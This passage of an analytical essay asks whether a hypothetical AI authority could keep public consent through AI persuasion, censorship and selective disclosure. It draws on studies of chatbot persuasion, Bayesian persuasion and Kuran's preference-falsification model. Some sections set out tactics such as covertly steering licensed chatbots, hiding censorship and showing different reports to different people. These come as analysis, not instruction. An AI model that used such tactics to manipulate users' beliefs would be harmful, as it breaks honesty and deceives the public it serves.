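| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on UK policy | 10 months (median) | 14% |

Human persuasion also fades. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the video of the teacher kept 56 per cent of its effect after five weeks, almost the same as the chatbots. In the 2026 follow-up, human persuaders kept only 5 per cent. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the slower humans did, even though its long, fast messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists expect opinions formed with little thought to be short-lived.

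The policy results suggest that most of the change in opinion fades quickly, but a small part may last much longer. If an effect lost 43 per cent of its size every five weeks, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, less than 1 per cent would be left after ten months. The 2026 follow-up found 14 per cent left, and the bottom of its confidence interval corresponds to about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models, participants and questions.

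For A2, the lasting shift of about two points matters more than the 13 points measured on the day. In survey experiments by Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, a single favourable sentence about an international organisation had roughly the same effect immediately. One conversation per person would therefore do little for an authority facing a loss of support like the EU's after 2007. It would have to keep talking to people, and these experiments do not show whether the lasting effects of many conversations add up.

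### Why corrections of fact may last longer

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI summarised the belief in one statement, the participant rated how likely it was to be true, and the AI then argued against it. In the later of their two 2026 experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of only 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. Nearly a quarter of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false.

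Facts accounted for most of the effect here too. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it told stories and appealed to sympathy for the victims of events such as the 9/11 attacks, and belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of a conversation. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, so an authority might not need to hide what its AI was doing.

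When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to be brief, it used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but its effect was not detectably weaker. This seems to conflict with the idea that AI persuades through the number of claims it makes. The researchers suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. But their experiment would have reliably detected only a loss of more than about half the effect, so the number of claims may still have mattered somewhat.

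This difference could help explain why factual corrections last. Someone who believes that the moon landing was faked may point to a flag that seems to wave where there is no air. Once they learn that a rod along its top edge held the flag out, they lose that reason, and little in daily life will restore it. An opinion about immigration usually depends on many things, including a person's values, party, neighbourhood and income. A chatbot can add a dozen facts on one side, but as the person forgets them, the older influences remain. Politicians and friends also keep arguing about immigration, whereas most people rarely hear anyone argue that the moon landing was faked.

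This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies differ in more than the type of belief, and the conspiracy follow-up lasted two months rather than ten. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers almost always measure whether opinions changed but rarely how they changed, even though the psychological process behind a change may affect how long it lasts.

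It is also unclear whether false beliefs planted by AI would last as long as true corrections. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can also move people towards conspiracy theories. The researchers measured belief before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and again after explaining the study to the participants. Leaving people misinformed for months would be unethical, so most of the evidence on lasting factual change comes from AI arguing for the truth. That evidence may not apply to an authority that used AI to cover up a real failure, because the AI would be arguing for something false.

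Even a lasting correction may apply only to the claim that AI corrected. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. They did 21 per cent better while discussing the items with an AI. But by the fourth week, their unaided performance on new items was 15.3 per cent worse than at the start. The study is small, so the size of that decline is uncertain. If the pattern is general, an authority would have to answer each new rumour separately, though people might also increasingly rely on its AI to tell them what was true.

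### Trust in an institution

None of the experiments described so far asked people about an institution. The closest test concerns American elections. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some received AI-written rebuttals of rumours about voter fraud or faulty voter lists, either as an article or in a conversation with a chatbot. Others received neutral material. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours.

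The rebuttals made people less confident in the rumours, both immediately and when the researchers interviewed them again the week after the election. They also raised confidence in the national election at first, but much of that gain was later lost. This may be because corrections of fact last longer than changes in broader judgments. The election result may also have hidden a lasting effect of the rebuttals, since voters usually become more confident in an election when their candidate wins and less confident when their candidate loses. Either way, the benefit to the institution was fragile. A global AI authority would face similar reactions whenever it made a decision with clear winners and losers.

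In an Australian experiment, *Can AI-Based Corrections Restore Trust in Electoral Integrity?*, Huang had an AI discuss people's own worries about elections with them, sometimes in the name of the Australian Electoral Commission. The conversations increased trust in electoral processes, especially among people who felt that the AI had treated them fairly and responded to what they said. Naming the commission had mixed results because it made some people find the AI more credible and others more suspicious of it.

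The available experiments on international bodies use messages without AI. Dellmuth and Tallberg tested how statements by member governments, campaign groups and international organisations affected what people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States thought of five such organisations, including the UN and the IMF. In related work, they found that governments and campaign groups influenced opinion more than the organisations did when speaking about themselves. An AI authority might have the same difficulty, and people who distrusted it would have a reason to distrust its chatbot.

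No published experiment appears to have tested whether talking to AI makes people believe that an international body has a right to rule. Trust in an election count is close to one part of legitimacy, the belief that an institution uses its authority properly. But A2 requires diffuse support. To test for it, researchers would have to have AI argue for an institution, wait for the institution to make an unpopular decision, and see whether people who had talked to the AI were more willing to accept that decision.

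### Getting people to listen

The volunteers in these experiments were also easier to reach than the public would be. They had chosen to take paid surveys, and in the 2026 contests with debaters, AI sent each of them roughly 1,800 words in a typical conversation. They could leave after two exchanges, but few unpaid people would read that much from a stranger about rail fares or housing. Science Media Centre Spain lists similar limits in a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, which did not measure how anyone actually voted and relied on volunteers who knew they were in an experiment.

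People may also not have had firm views on many of the policy statements. Lin and colleagues' study tested something harder to change, the choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is about four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The shift towards Harris was less than a third of the shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, though the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. After some years in power, an authority that refused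 licences and punished states would probably divide people as candidates do, which would make them harder to move. They would be harder still to move if they suspected the AI of political bias, which *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found makes an AI less persuasive.

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, and most experiments guarantee the first step. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to account for both steps and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they thought traditional campaigns could reach large numbers of people much more easily.

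An AI authority might not face that problem in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the authority licensed those systems and could influence their answers, it would not need to pay for anyone's attention, because people would come with their own questions. But those conversations would usually be about homework, recipes or work, and people would soon notice if an AI kept steering them towards the merits of its regulator. It would be easier for the authority to wait until someone asked about it. This would reach people who were curious or angry about the authority but miss those who never thought about it. The authority might not need to win their support until a crisis.

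## Whether repeated persuasion could hold up belief in an institution

An authority that depended on public support would have its AI talk to each person repeatedly, perhaps every month for as long as the authority existed. This would sustain belief only if the effects built up, or if each conversation at least restored what had faded since the last.

### A model of a permanent campaign

Suppose each conversation raises a person's support by *E* points, and a share *r* of the total gain survives until the next conversation. The person is *E* points above their starting level after one conversation, *E* + *rE* after two, and *E* + *rE* + *r*²*E* after three. Since *r* is less than 1, each new term is smaller than the one before, and the gain just after each conversation levels off at *E* ÷ (1 − *r*). Just before the next conversation, it has dropped to *r* times that level.

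*E* can be set at 12.9 points, the amount by which AI moved the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues later contacted again in their *Levers* study. *r* can be set at 0.39, since the study found 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remaining after one month. With monthly conversations, the gain then settles at about 21 points after each conversation and 8 points before the next. New adults would come within 6 per cent of the full gain after three conversations, so the campaign could bring each generation up to the same level in a few months, as A2 requires. But if the campaign stopped, a gain of 21 points would shrink to about one point within three months.

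The ten-month follow-up leads to a very different estimate. If the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, shrinking by the same proportion each month, *r* would be about 0.83, and monthly conversations would produce a gain of about 74 points. Someone who started at 40 would end up at 114 on a 100-point scale.

Neither value of *r* fits both studies, because most of a change in opinion seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. Allowing for this makes the forecast even less believable. Suppose 80 per cent of each effect fades quickly and 20 per cent slowly, at rates that match both follow-ups. If effects still added up, monthly conversations would raise support by about 40 points in the first year and about 99 points in the long run, because the slow remainders accumulate. The mistake must therefore be adding the effects together. More frequent conversations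 lead to the same problem. Even if only 39 per cent of each effect survived each month, the effects of daily conversations would add up to more than 400 points.

The effects of repeated conversations cannot add up in full, because people have less room to move as they approach full agreement. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. The researchers think lack of room may be part of the reason. One way to allow for this is to assume that each conversation closes a fixed share of the distance to full agreement. For someone who starts at 40 out of 100, a gain of 12.9 points closes 21.5 per cent of the remaining 60. A more cautious assumption is that later conversations only restore what has faded.

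| What each later conversation does | Peak gain if 39% survives a month | Peak gain if 83% survives a month |
|---|---|---|
| Restores what has faded | 13 | 13 |
| Closes 21.5% of the remaining distance to 100 | 19 | 37 |
| Adds the full 12.9 points | 21 | 74 |

The range is wide even without the bottom row. More follow-up studies of single conversations would not narrow the range much, because the main unknown is how much a second conversation adds to the effect of the first.

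The gain levels off under every assumption in the table. A permanent campaign might therefore lower an authority's yearly risk of losing consent, but it would not make that risk keep shrinking, as it must for the authority to last for ever. For that, either the AI would have to keep improving indefinitely, on a scale that stops at 100, or something other than persuasion would have to keep lowering the risk.

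### What happens when people hear an argument again

In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend combined earlier experiments and found that people's attitudes to a product were most favourable after about ten exposures. In a 1979 study, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had students listen to the same argument one, three or five times. Agreement rose at first and then fell. They suggested that a little repetition helps people take in the arguments, while too much bores or irritates them, and they start to think of objections.

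Repeating a message in the real world doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either. In 2006 the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, to randomize where and when it ran its early television ads. The ads moved voters strongly towards Perry, but the effect was gone within a week or two.

An AI could avoid some of this tedium by making a different case each month. We can estimate how much that would help from the link between the number of factual claims and persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 4.2 points more persuasive when it made about 37 claims per conversation than when they slowed it down to about 12. If the number of claims caused the whole difference, each doubling was worth about 2.6 points. Twelve conversations with 37 new claims each would contain 444 claims, which is about 3.6 doublings from the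 first conversation's 37, and would add roughly 9 points to the first conversation's effect, before any fading. This is only a rough guide, because it applies a pattern from single conversations to a whole year and assumes that the authority has 444 different claims to make in its favor.

There is little direct evidence on repeated AI persuasion. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' volunteers came back for several sessions, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a topic for future work.

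*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing repeated persuasion. In the study, 770 Italian adults each talked to one AI model about one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion. But the study had no control group to show how opinions would have changed without the AI, and self-reported change is weaker evidence than ratings taken before and after. The dataset may help researchers see who is receptive to persuasion, but it cannot show whether persuasion builds up over repeated conversations.

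Keeping an audience can be hard. In the study, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. A campaign with similar losses would soon be reaching mainly people who enjoyed the conversations.

More people stayed in a British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers asked 2,028 adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. They altered the model's internal workings to make it warm and friendly for some people and cold and formal for others. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown used to the cold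 ones. People rated both about equally helpful throughout.

An authority that relied on an AI's charm could therefore expect it to wear off within weeks, while usefulness would last longer. But people grew more attached in one respect: they became sadder about ending their conversations as the month went on, even though they felt less understood. About 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Wanting to keep talking to a chatbot is different from believing that its owner has a right to rule, but it would keep people exposed to the owner's messages.

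One result from the same trial suggests that repetition can shift a general belief. After a month with the warm versions, which spoke as if they had feelings and experiences, people were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is conscious than people who had used the cold versions. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation, and their answers to the same questions a month later showed no detectable difference between the warm and cold versions. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many. The people with only one conversation also had a month to forget it, while the others answered at the end of four weeks of regular use, so repetition may have strengthened the belief or only kept it from fading.

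This is more interesting for A2 than another experiment on policy arguments, because people seem to have drawn a conclusion about AI from how it behaved towards them, without being argued into it. After months of help from an authority's AI, they might similarly see the authority as competent and fair, without any propaganda. That is an inference from one belief about AI, and poor help could have the opposite effect.

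### Distrust of the source

Repetition also gives people time to ask who is talking to them and why. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to change their minds without making anything up. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also described the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes ChatGPT, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

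Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40). It also reduced the share of people who gave up the claim entirely from 34 to 22 per cent. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more, but most of the persuasive effect remained. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which would matter more to a monthly campaign than to a single conversation.

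A less partisan warning had a larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut opinion change by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. Trust in AI in general did not fall detectably, so people seem to have become warier of this kind of conversation rather than of AI as a whole.

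These results seem to conflict with those of Costello and colleagues, who found that announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference when it argued against conspiracy theories. The type of belief may explain the difference. A conspiracy theory often rests on a claim that evidence can refute, whoever presents it. Orchinik and Rand, who caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, used political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, where people have more reason to care about what the speaker has left out. Whether an authority should have power over states is that kind of issue. An authority might therefore be able to correct a false rumour about itself even among people who distrust it, but find it much harder to convince them that it has a right to rule.

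Knowing that a message comes from an AI seems to matter less than knowing whose interests it serves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. An authority praising itself has an obvious interest, and critics could remind people of it as often as the AI spoke. In the model, halving *E* halves the gain from a simple additive campaign. Reducing *E* by 48 per cent would lower the peak from 21 points to 11, and reducing it by 28 per cent would lower it to 15. Nobody has tested whether monthly warnings would lose their effect or make people more suspicious.

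People might distrust a message less if it comes from an unexpected messenger. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People whose chatbot agreed with them and spoke for the opposing party felt about 4 points warmer towards that party than people whose chatbot agreed with them and spoke for their own, but their views on the issue did not change.

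At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. This is discouraging for A2, because warmth towards a party is closer to diffuse support than an opinion about rail fares is. An authority would also have trouble using this method repeatedly, because if its usual opponents defended it every month, people would stop being surprised and might suspect that the opponents were being paid.

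### Praise, criticism and self-promotion

Research on ordinary international organisations also shows that people distrust interested sources. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy Politics*, found that campaign groups and member governments could change citizens' opinions of these organisations, but that the organisations' praise of themselves had no detectable benefit. Confidence in them fell sharply when they admitted mistakes, probably because people find admissions more believable than self-praise.

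If an authority boasts, people discount what it says, and if it is honest about a failure, it loses legitimacy immediately. But a body that regularly admitted its mistakes might become more believable over the years, and its praise for itself might then start to work. The experiments do not test this, because each person read only one message.

Criticism also had more effect than praise in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and for each of the four organisations that the messages affected (the EU, the IMF, the UN and the World Trade Organization). It did not matter whether the message was about how the organisation makes decisions or what it achieves. To offset criticism, an organisation would need more or better messages than its critics.

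Some attacks have little effect, though. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that messages moved opinion less often for the EU and the North American Free Trade Agreement, which people had argued about for years, than for the IMF, the UN and the World Trade Organization. Cues from political parties about NATO and the UN mainly influenced Democrats in the United States, and had much less effect on Republicans or Germans. Outside experiments, American confidence in the UN rose during the 2010s even though the US government repeatedly attacked the international order it belongs to.

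Hardened opinions make it difficult for critics to turn people against an authority, but also for the authority's AI to win over the critics' supporters. When an authority is new, the public would not yet have firm views, and both sides could win people over fairly easily. After 20 years of argument over licences and penalties, neither side might persuade many people. An authority that wanted to use persuasion would do best to start early, before opinions harden.

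An AI authority could also truthfully present itself as a security body. In a further experiment, Dellmuth and Tallberg told Americans and Germans about invented organisations with different purposes. Americans had less confidence in a body that worked on climate change or free trade than in one that kept the peace, and Germans had less confidence in one that worked on free trade or public health. But purpose mattered less than how the organisation worked and what it achieved, and messages cannot change either of those.

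Dellmuth and Tallberg cite earlier work finding that international organisations are also credible sources on the conduct of states. An organisation might therefore gain more from a well-documented report on a government that broke the rules than from describing its own virtues. But the accused government would answer through its own media, and citizens tend to listen to their own government, especially if they support the party in power.

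An authority's safest course would be to leave its defence to governments, campaign groups and scientists whom people already trust. Its AI could supply them with arguments. But they would help only while they agreed with the authority, and the value of their support would depend on their freedom to disagree publicly.

### Rival persuaders

In most of the AI experiments, one persuader had a person's whole attention. But an authority's critics would have AI too, and people would hear from both sides.

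Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing messages before chatbots arrived. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they report that opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them at the same time. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought the issue through as they read, however, kept the opinion they had formed first.

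In the model of a permanent campaign, the authority and an equally persuasive critic each talk to everyone once a month, two weeks apart, and 39 per cent of each effect survives a month. Opinion would keep swinging between about 8 points above its starting level, after each conversation with the authority, and about 8 points below it, after each conversation with the critic. The two effects would cancel out over a year, but a vote on leaving could come when opinion was high or low, so both sides would do best to save their effort for the final week before the vote.

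Wider reach would help the authority more than better models. In the additive model, the average gain over time depends on the effect of each conversation multiplied by how often they take place. The *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues estimates that an AI model trained with ten times as much computing power gains 1.6 points more per conversation. If the authority had such an advantage, both sides talked to everyone once a month, and 39 per cent of each effect survived a month, the authority would lead by about 2 points of support on average. If both had equally good models but the critic reached people only once every four months, the authority would lead by about 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that, for online content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

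Opposing campaigns also don't cancel out if they reach different people. Supporters of the authority might choose an assistant that speaks well of it, and opponents one that attacks it. Average opinion would stay the same while the two groups moved apart. For an authority that needed the consent of every party that might govern a major country, this could be worse than losing a few points of support everywhere. Critics may also have more persuasive allies than any authority does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with persuaders who were strangers, and caution that its lead may not extend to those whom people already know and trust, such as friends or doctors.

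Under A4, the authority has better AI than everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways such an advantage could lead to influence. If only some groups can obtain the most persuasive systems, those groups gain. If everyone can use them, the companies that build them gain, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. An authority that licensed the best models could gain similar influence without writing any messages, as long as the models argued its case readily and its critics' case badly. This might be harder to notice than propaganda, but a critic could expose it by asking the same model to argue both sides and publishing the results.

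Unless the authority also suppressed older and smaller models, its opponents could still use them, and on present evidence those models would be good enough for opponents to keep competing. The authority could gain an advantage if its models became better at making changes of opinion last. In the additive model, raising the share of the effect that survives a month from 39 to 70 per cent would do about as much as doubling the effect of every conversation. Rivals would find this improvement harder to spot because it would not show up in a test taken straight after a conversation. Most experiments that compare models and strategies do no later tests, so they could miss gains in durability, which a permanent campaign would need most.

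## What information control can and cannot do for an authority

Persuasion is easier when nobody can answer back. Under A3, the authority would censor, monitor people and disclose information selectively so that the public saw fewer of its failures. These measures can change what people believe about the authority, hide what other people believe, or make dissent risky. Any of these effects can prevent open opposition, but only changing what people believe about the authority produces legitimacy.

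In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran built a model that can represent all three effects. A person has to side in public with either the government or its opponents. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with the side's share of the public. But people also dislike preference falsification, Kuran's term for publicly stating a view one does not hold. They ignore the effect of their choice on who wins, because one person among millions makes almost no difference.

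Let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely against it), and let *S* be the share of the public that the person expects to oppose it openly. Suppose, for illustration, that siding with a group is worth twice its share of the public, that honesty is worth 1 minus the gap between what a person thinks and says, and that open opposition carries a penalty *c*. Opposing the government is then worth 2*S* + *x* − *c*, and supporting it is worth 2(1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person speaks out when

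*S* > (3 + *c* − 2*x*) ÷ 4.

Without a penalty, a convinced opponent (*x* = 1) speaks out if they expect more than 25 per cent of the public to do the same. The government can raise this threshold to 50 per cent by persuading the person halfway (*x* = 0.5) or by imposing a penalty of 1. Without doing either, it can also hide other dissenters, so that someone who would have seen 30 per cent of the public in opposition thinks it is 10 per cent. The person stays silent in every case, so an observer can't tell from the silence which method the government used. But only the persuaded person has a reason to support the government after the penalties and censorship end.

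### How much selective disclosure can achieve

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an audience that should be very hard to manipulate, a rational person who knows how and why the speaker chose the information. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor tries to convince a judge. The same numbers work for an authority trying to convince a citizen.

Suppose the citizen thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the authority deserves obedience, and will obey if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The authority can commission an audit that always clears it if it deserves obedience, and clears it three times in seven if it does not. The audit clears the authority in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases. The authority deserves obedience in half of those cases, so a clean audit raises the citizen's belief to exactly 50 per cent.

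| What the authority discloses | Chance that the citizen obeys | Belief when obeying | Belief when refusing | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Everything | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| The lenient audit | 60% | 50% | 0% | 30% |

No method of disclosure can make the citizen obey more than 60 per cent of the time. A rational person's later beliefs must average out to the starting belief, because anyone who expected to be more convinced tomorrow should already be more convinced today. The citizen starts with a belief of 30 per cent and obeys only when it reaches 50 per cent, so obeying more than 60 per cent of the time would put the average above 30 per cent. In general, the highest possible rate of obedience is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for obedience. Punishment can raise this limit, though further audits cannot, because a frightened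 citizen may obey with a belief of only 40 per cent. The limit then rises to 75 per cent, but the extra obedience comes from fear.

The support that the audit wins is also shallow. Citizens who obey are indifferent between obeying and refusing, while those who refuse are certain that the authority is undeserving. Diffuse support, which survives bad news, would require much more confidence. A trusted authority also has a stronger motive for secrecy than a distrusted one. If citizens already see a 60 per cent chance that the authority deserves obedience, it should disclose nothing, because everyone obeys and news could only reduce obedience.

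Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the authority and citizens start with the same belief, that citizens update it correctly and have no other source of information, and that the authority cannot pay or punish anyone. The authority must also publish whatever the audit finds. Kamenica (2019) notes that this gives the speaker more power to commit than other models of communication do. The authority may be able to withhold a bad audit without changing the result, since citizens who know that an audit took place will take silence to mean failure. But if it could forge a good audit, it always would, so citizens would learn nothing from audits and would refuse to obey.

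An untrustworthy authority can do no better than the ceiling, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the speaker more. To reach the ceiling, an authority needs an auditor it cannot overrule. An authority that had brought every independent institution under its control would have trouble finding one.

AI makes it easy to tell different people different things, which could help an authority that needs only half the public to obey. Suppose a deserving authority sends everyone a clean report, while an undeserving one sends clean reports to a random half of the public and bad reports to the rest six times in seven, and otherwise sends everyone a bad report. Each citizen's chance of receiving a clean report from an undeserving authority is still 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7, so anyone who receives one should still believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the authority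 is deserving. But at least half the public now obeys in 0.3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 90 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for a public audit. This works only if people do not compare their reports, because a bad report proves that the authority is undeserving.

### When people do not know about the filter

The ceiling disappears if people underestimate how much the authority is hiding. After a clean report, a citizen believes with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*) that the authority deserves obedience, where *q* is the citizen's estimate of how often an undeserving authority would receive such a report. The citizen obeys if *q* is at most 3/7, or about 43 per cent, even if the true figure is 100 per cent. If an authority secretly suppressed every bad report while the public thought that bad reports always came out, everyone would be certain that it deserved obedience.

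This belief would last only while the censorship stayed secret. If a leak raised people's estimate to 60 per cent, a clean report would leave them only 42 per cent confident, and they would all stop obeying even though the authority had not changed its conduct. Real people would have different suspicions, so obedience would fall less suddenly, but the authority would still have to hide its censorship as well as its failures.

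Conspicuous censorship can make people curious. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government abruptly blocked Instagram. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the block led many users to get tools for evading censorship, which they then used to reach other blocked sites, including Twitter and Facebook. Users would not have had this reason to look for such tools if they had never noticed the censorship.

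Censors also benefit when people have little interest in censored information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. But when Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They passed on little of what they had learned to their roommates.

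The experiment gives A3 mixed support. Censorship kept these students' trust in the government higher than it would otherwise have been, and it took little effort because few of them tried to get around it. But those who did read foreign news came to trust the government less, and their trust did not soon recover. A shock that made many people curious at once could lower trust in a similar way on a large scale. The students were young, educated and living in the capital, so other groups might react differently.

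### Regimes that manage information

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many recent autocrats rule mainly by appearing competent. *Informational Autocrats* (2019) describes rulers who hold elections, tolerate a few critical newspapers and use little open violence, but make sure most people hear a favourable account of their performance. In their later book, *Spin Dictators*, they classify about one in eight of the dictators who took power in the 1970s as ruling this way, compared with about half of those who took power in the 2000s.

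In their theory, an informed minority can see how the ruler is really performing, and the ruler has to buy its silence or censor it. This becomes more expensive as more people become educated and well connected. Everyone can also see a bad enough failure for themselves, because people don't need a newspaper to notice empty shops. Rulers may then turn to fear. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's government closed most of the remaining independent media and threatened long prison sentences for spreading "false information" about the army.

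For an AI authority, the informed minority would include member governments, AI developers and its own staff. These groups would know which licences the authority had refused and which incidents it had concealed. The authority would also depend on them for money, enforcement and daily work. Selective disclosure would therefore work best on ordinary citizens, who have the least direct power over the authority.

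AI could make it easier for an authority to silence informed critics, for example by finding leaks quickly. It could also filter what ordinary people learn. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) found that chatbots from Chinese companies refused questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign chatbots did, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that chatbots from American companies described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently because their training text included state media. An authority might therefore influence models it does not control by filling the internet with its own material.

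These studies examined the chatbots' answers, which may not have changed anyone's beliefs. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. The more respondents trusted institutions, the greater the advantage the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had over ChatGPT in emotional trust and perceived competence. The respondents were mostly young, many of them students, and a single survey can't show whether trust in institutions leads to trust in a chatbot or the other way round. If trust in institutions comes first, an authority's chatbot would be most credible to people who already believed in the authority, and would do little to win back those who had stopped.

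### How hidden dissent can surface suddenly

An authority may be able to survive without changing anyone's mind if people who dislike it don't know how many others do too. Granovetter (1978) described such situations in terms of thresholds. A person's threshold for joining a riot is the share of the group they would have to see join first. Instigators have a threshold of 0 per cent, and people who would never join have a threshold of 100 per cent.

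Kuran uses an example with ten people, each of whom will dissent openly once a certain share of the group does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 dissents, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody else joins. But if a personal grievance lowers one of the thresholds of 20 to 10, that person joins too and dissent reaches 20 per cent. That brings in the person whose threshold is still 20, and each new dissenter triggers the next until 90 per cent of the group, everyone but the person with a threshold of 100, is in open opposition.

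The average threshold fell only from 47 to 46, so a survey of private discontent would have given almost no warning. A group can also be more discontented but quieter. If one person has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have thresholds of 20, the average is 18, yet dissent stays at 10 per cent because the other nine won't join until it reaches 20 per cent. A cascade continues only if enough people join at each step to bring in those at the next.

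Hidden discontent can surprise even the people who lead a revolution. Kuran notes that in September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power after the revolution, privately told his associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

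Chinese censors seem to concentrate on stopping this kind of chain reaction. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) compared social media posts before and after censors removed some of them. Harsh criticism of the government often stayed up, but censors tended to delete posts about events that could bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government. This policy prevents people from coordinating, but it does not make them think better of the government.

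Suppressing criticism may still produce sincere support over generations. *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a Living Economics teaching page on Kuran's work, describes how a view that people dare not voice can disappear because nobody hears it any more. Someone who has never heard that women should be as well educated as men may not think of it. Similarly, if an authority suppressed criticism for 80 years, some adults might never have heard the case for abolishing it, and some of their support would be sincere. But suppression works best against abstract ideas. If the authority keeps refusing people things they want, they can form a grievance without hearing anyone else's.

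### The collapse of communist rule in 1989

Between June and December 1989, communist parties lost power or their monopoly on it in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. Kuran's explanation, in *Now out of Never* (1991), is that people had pretended to support governments they privately despised. This gave the governments "an aura of invincibility" and misled everyone, including the people pretending, about the chances of an uprising.

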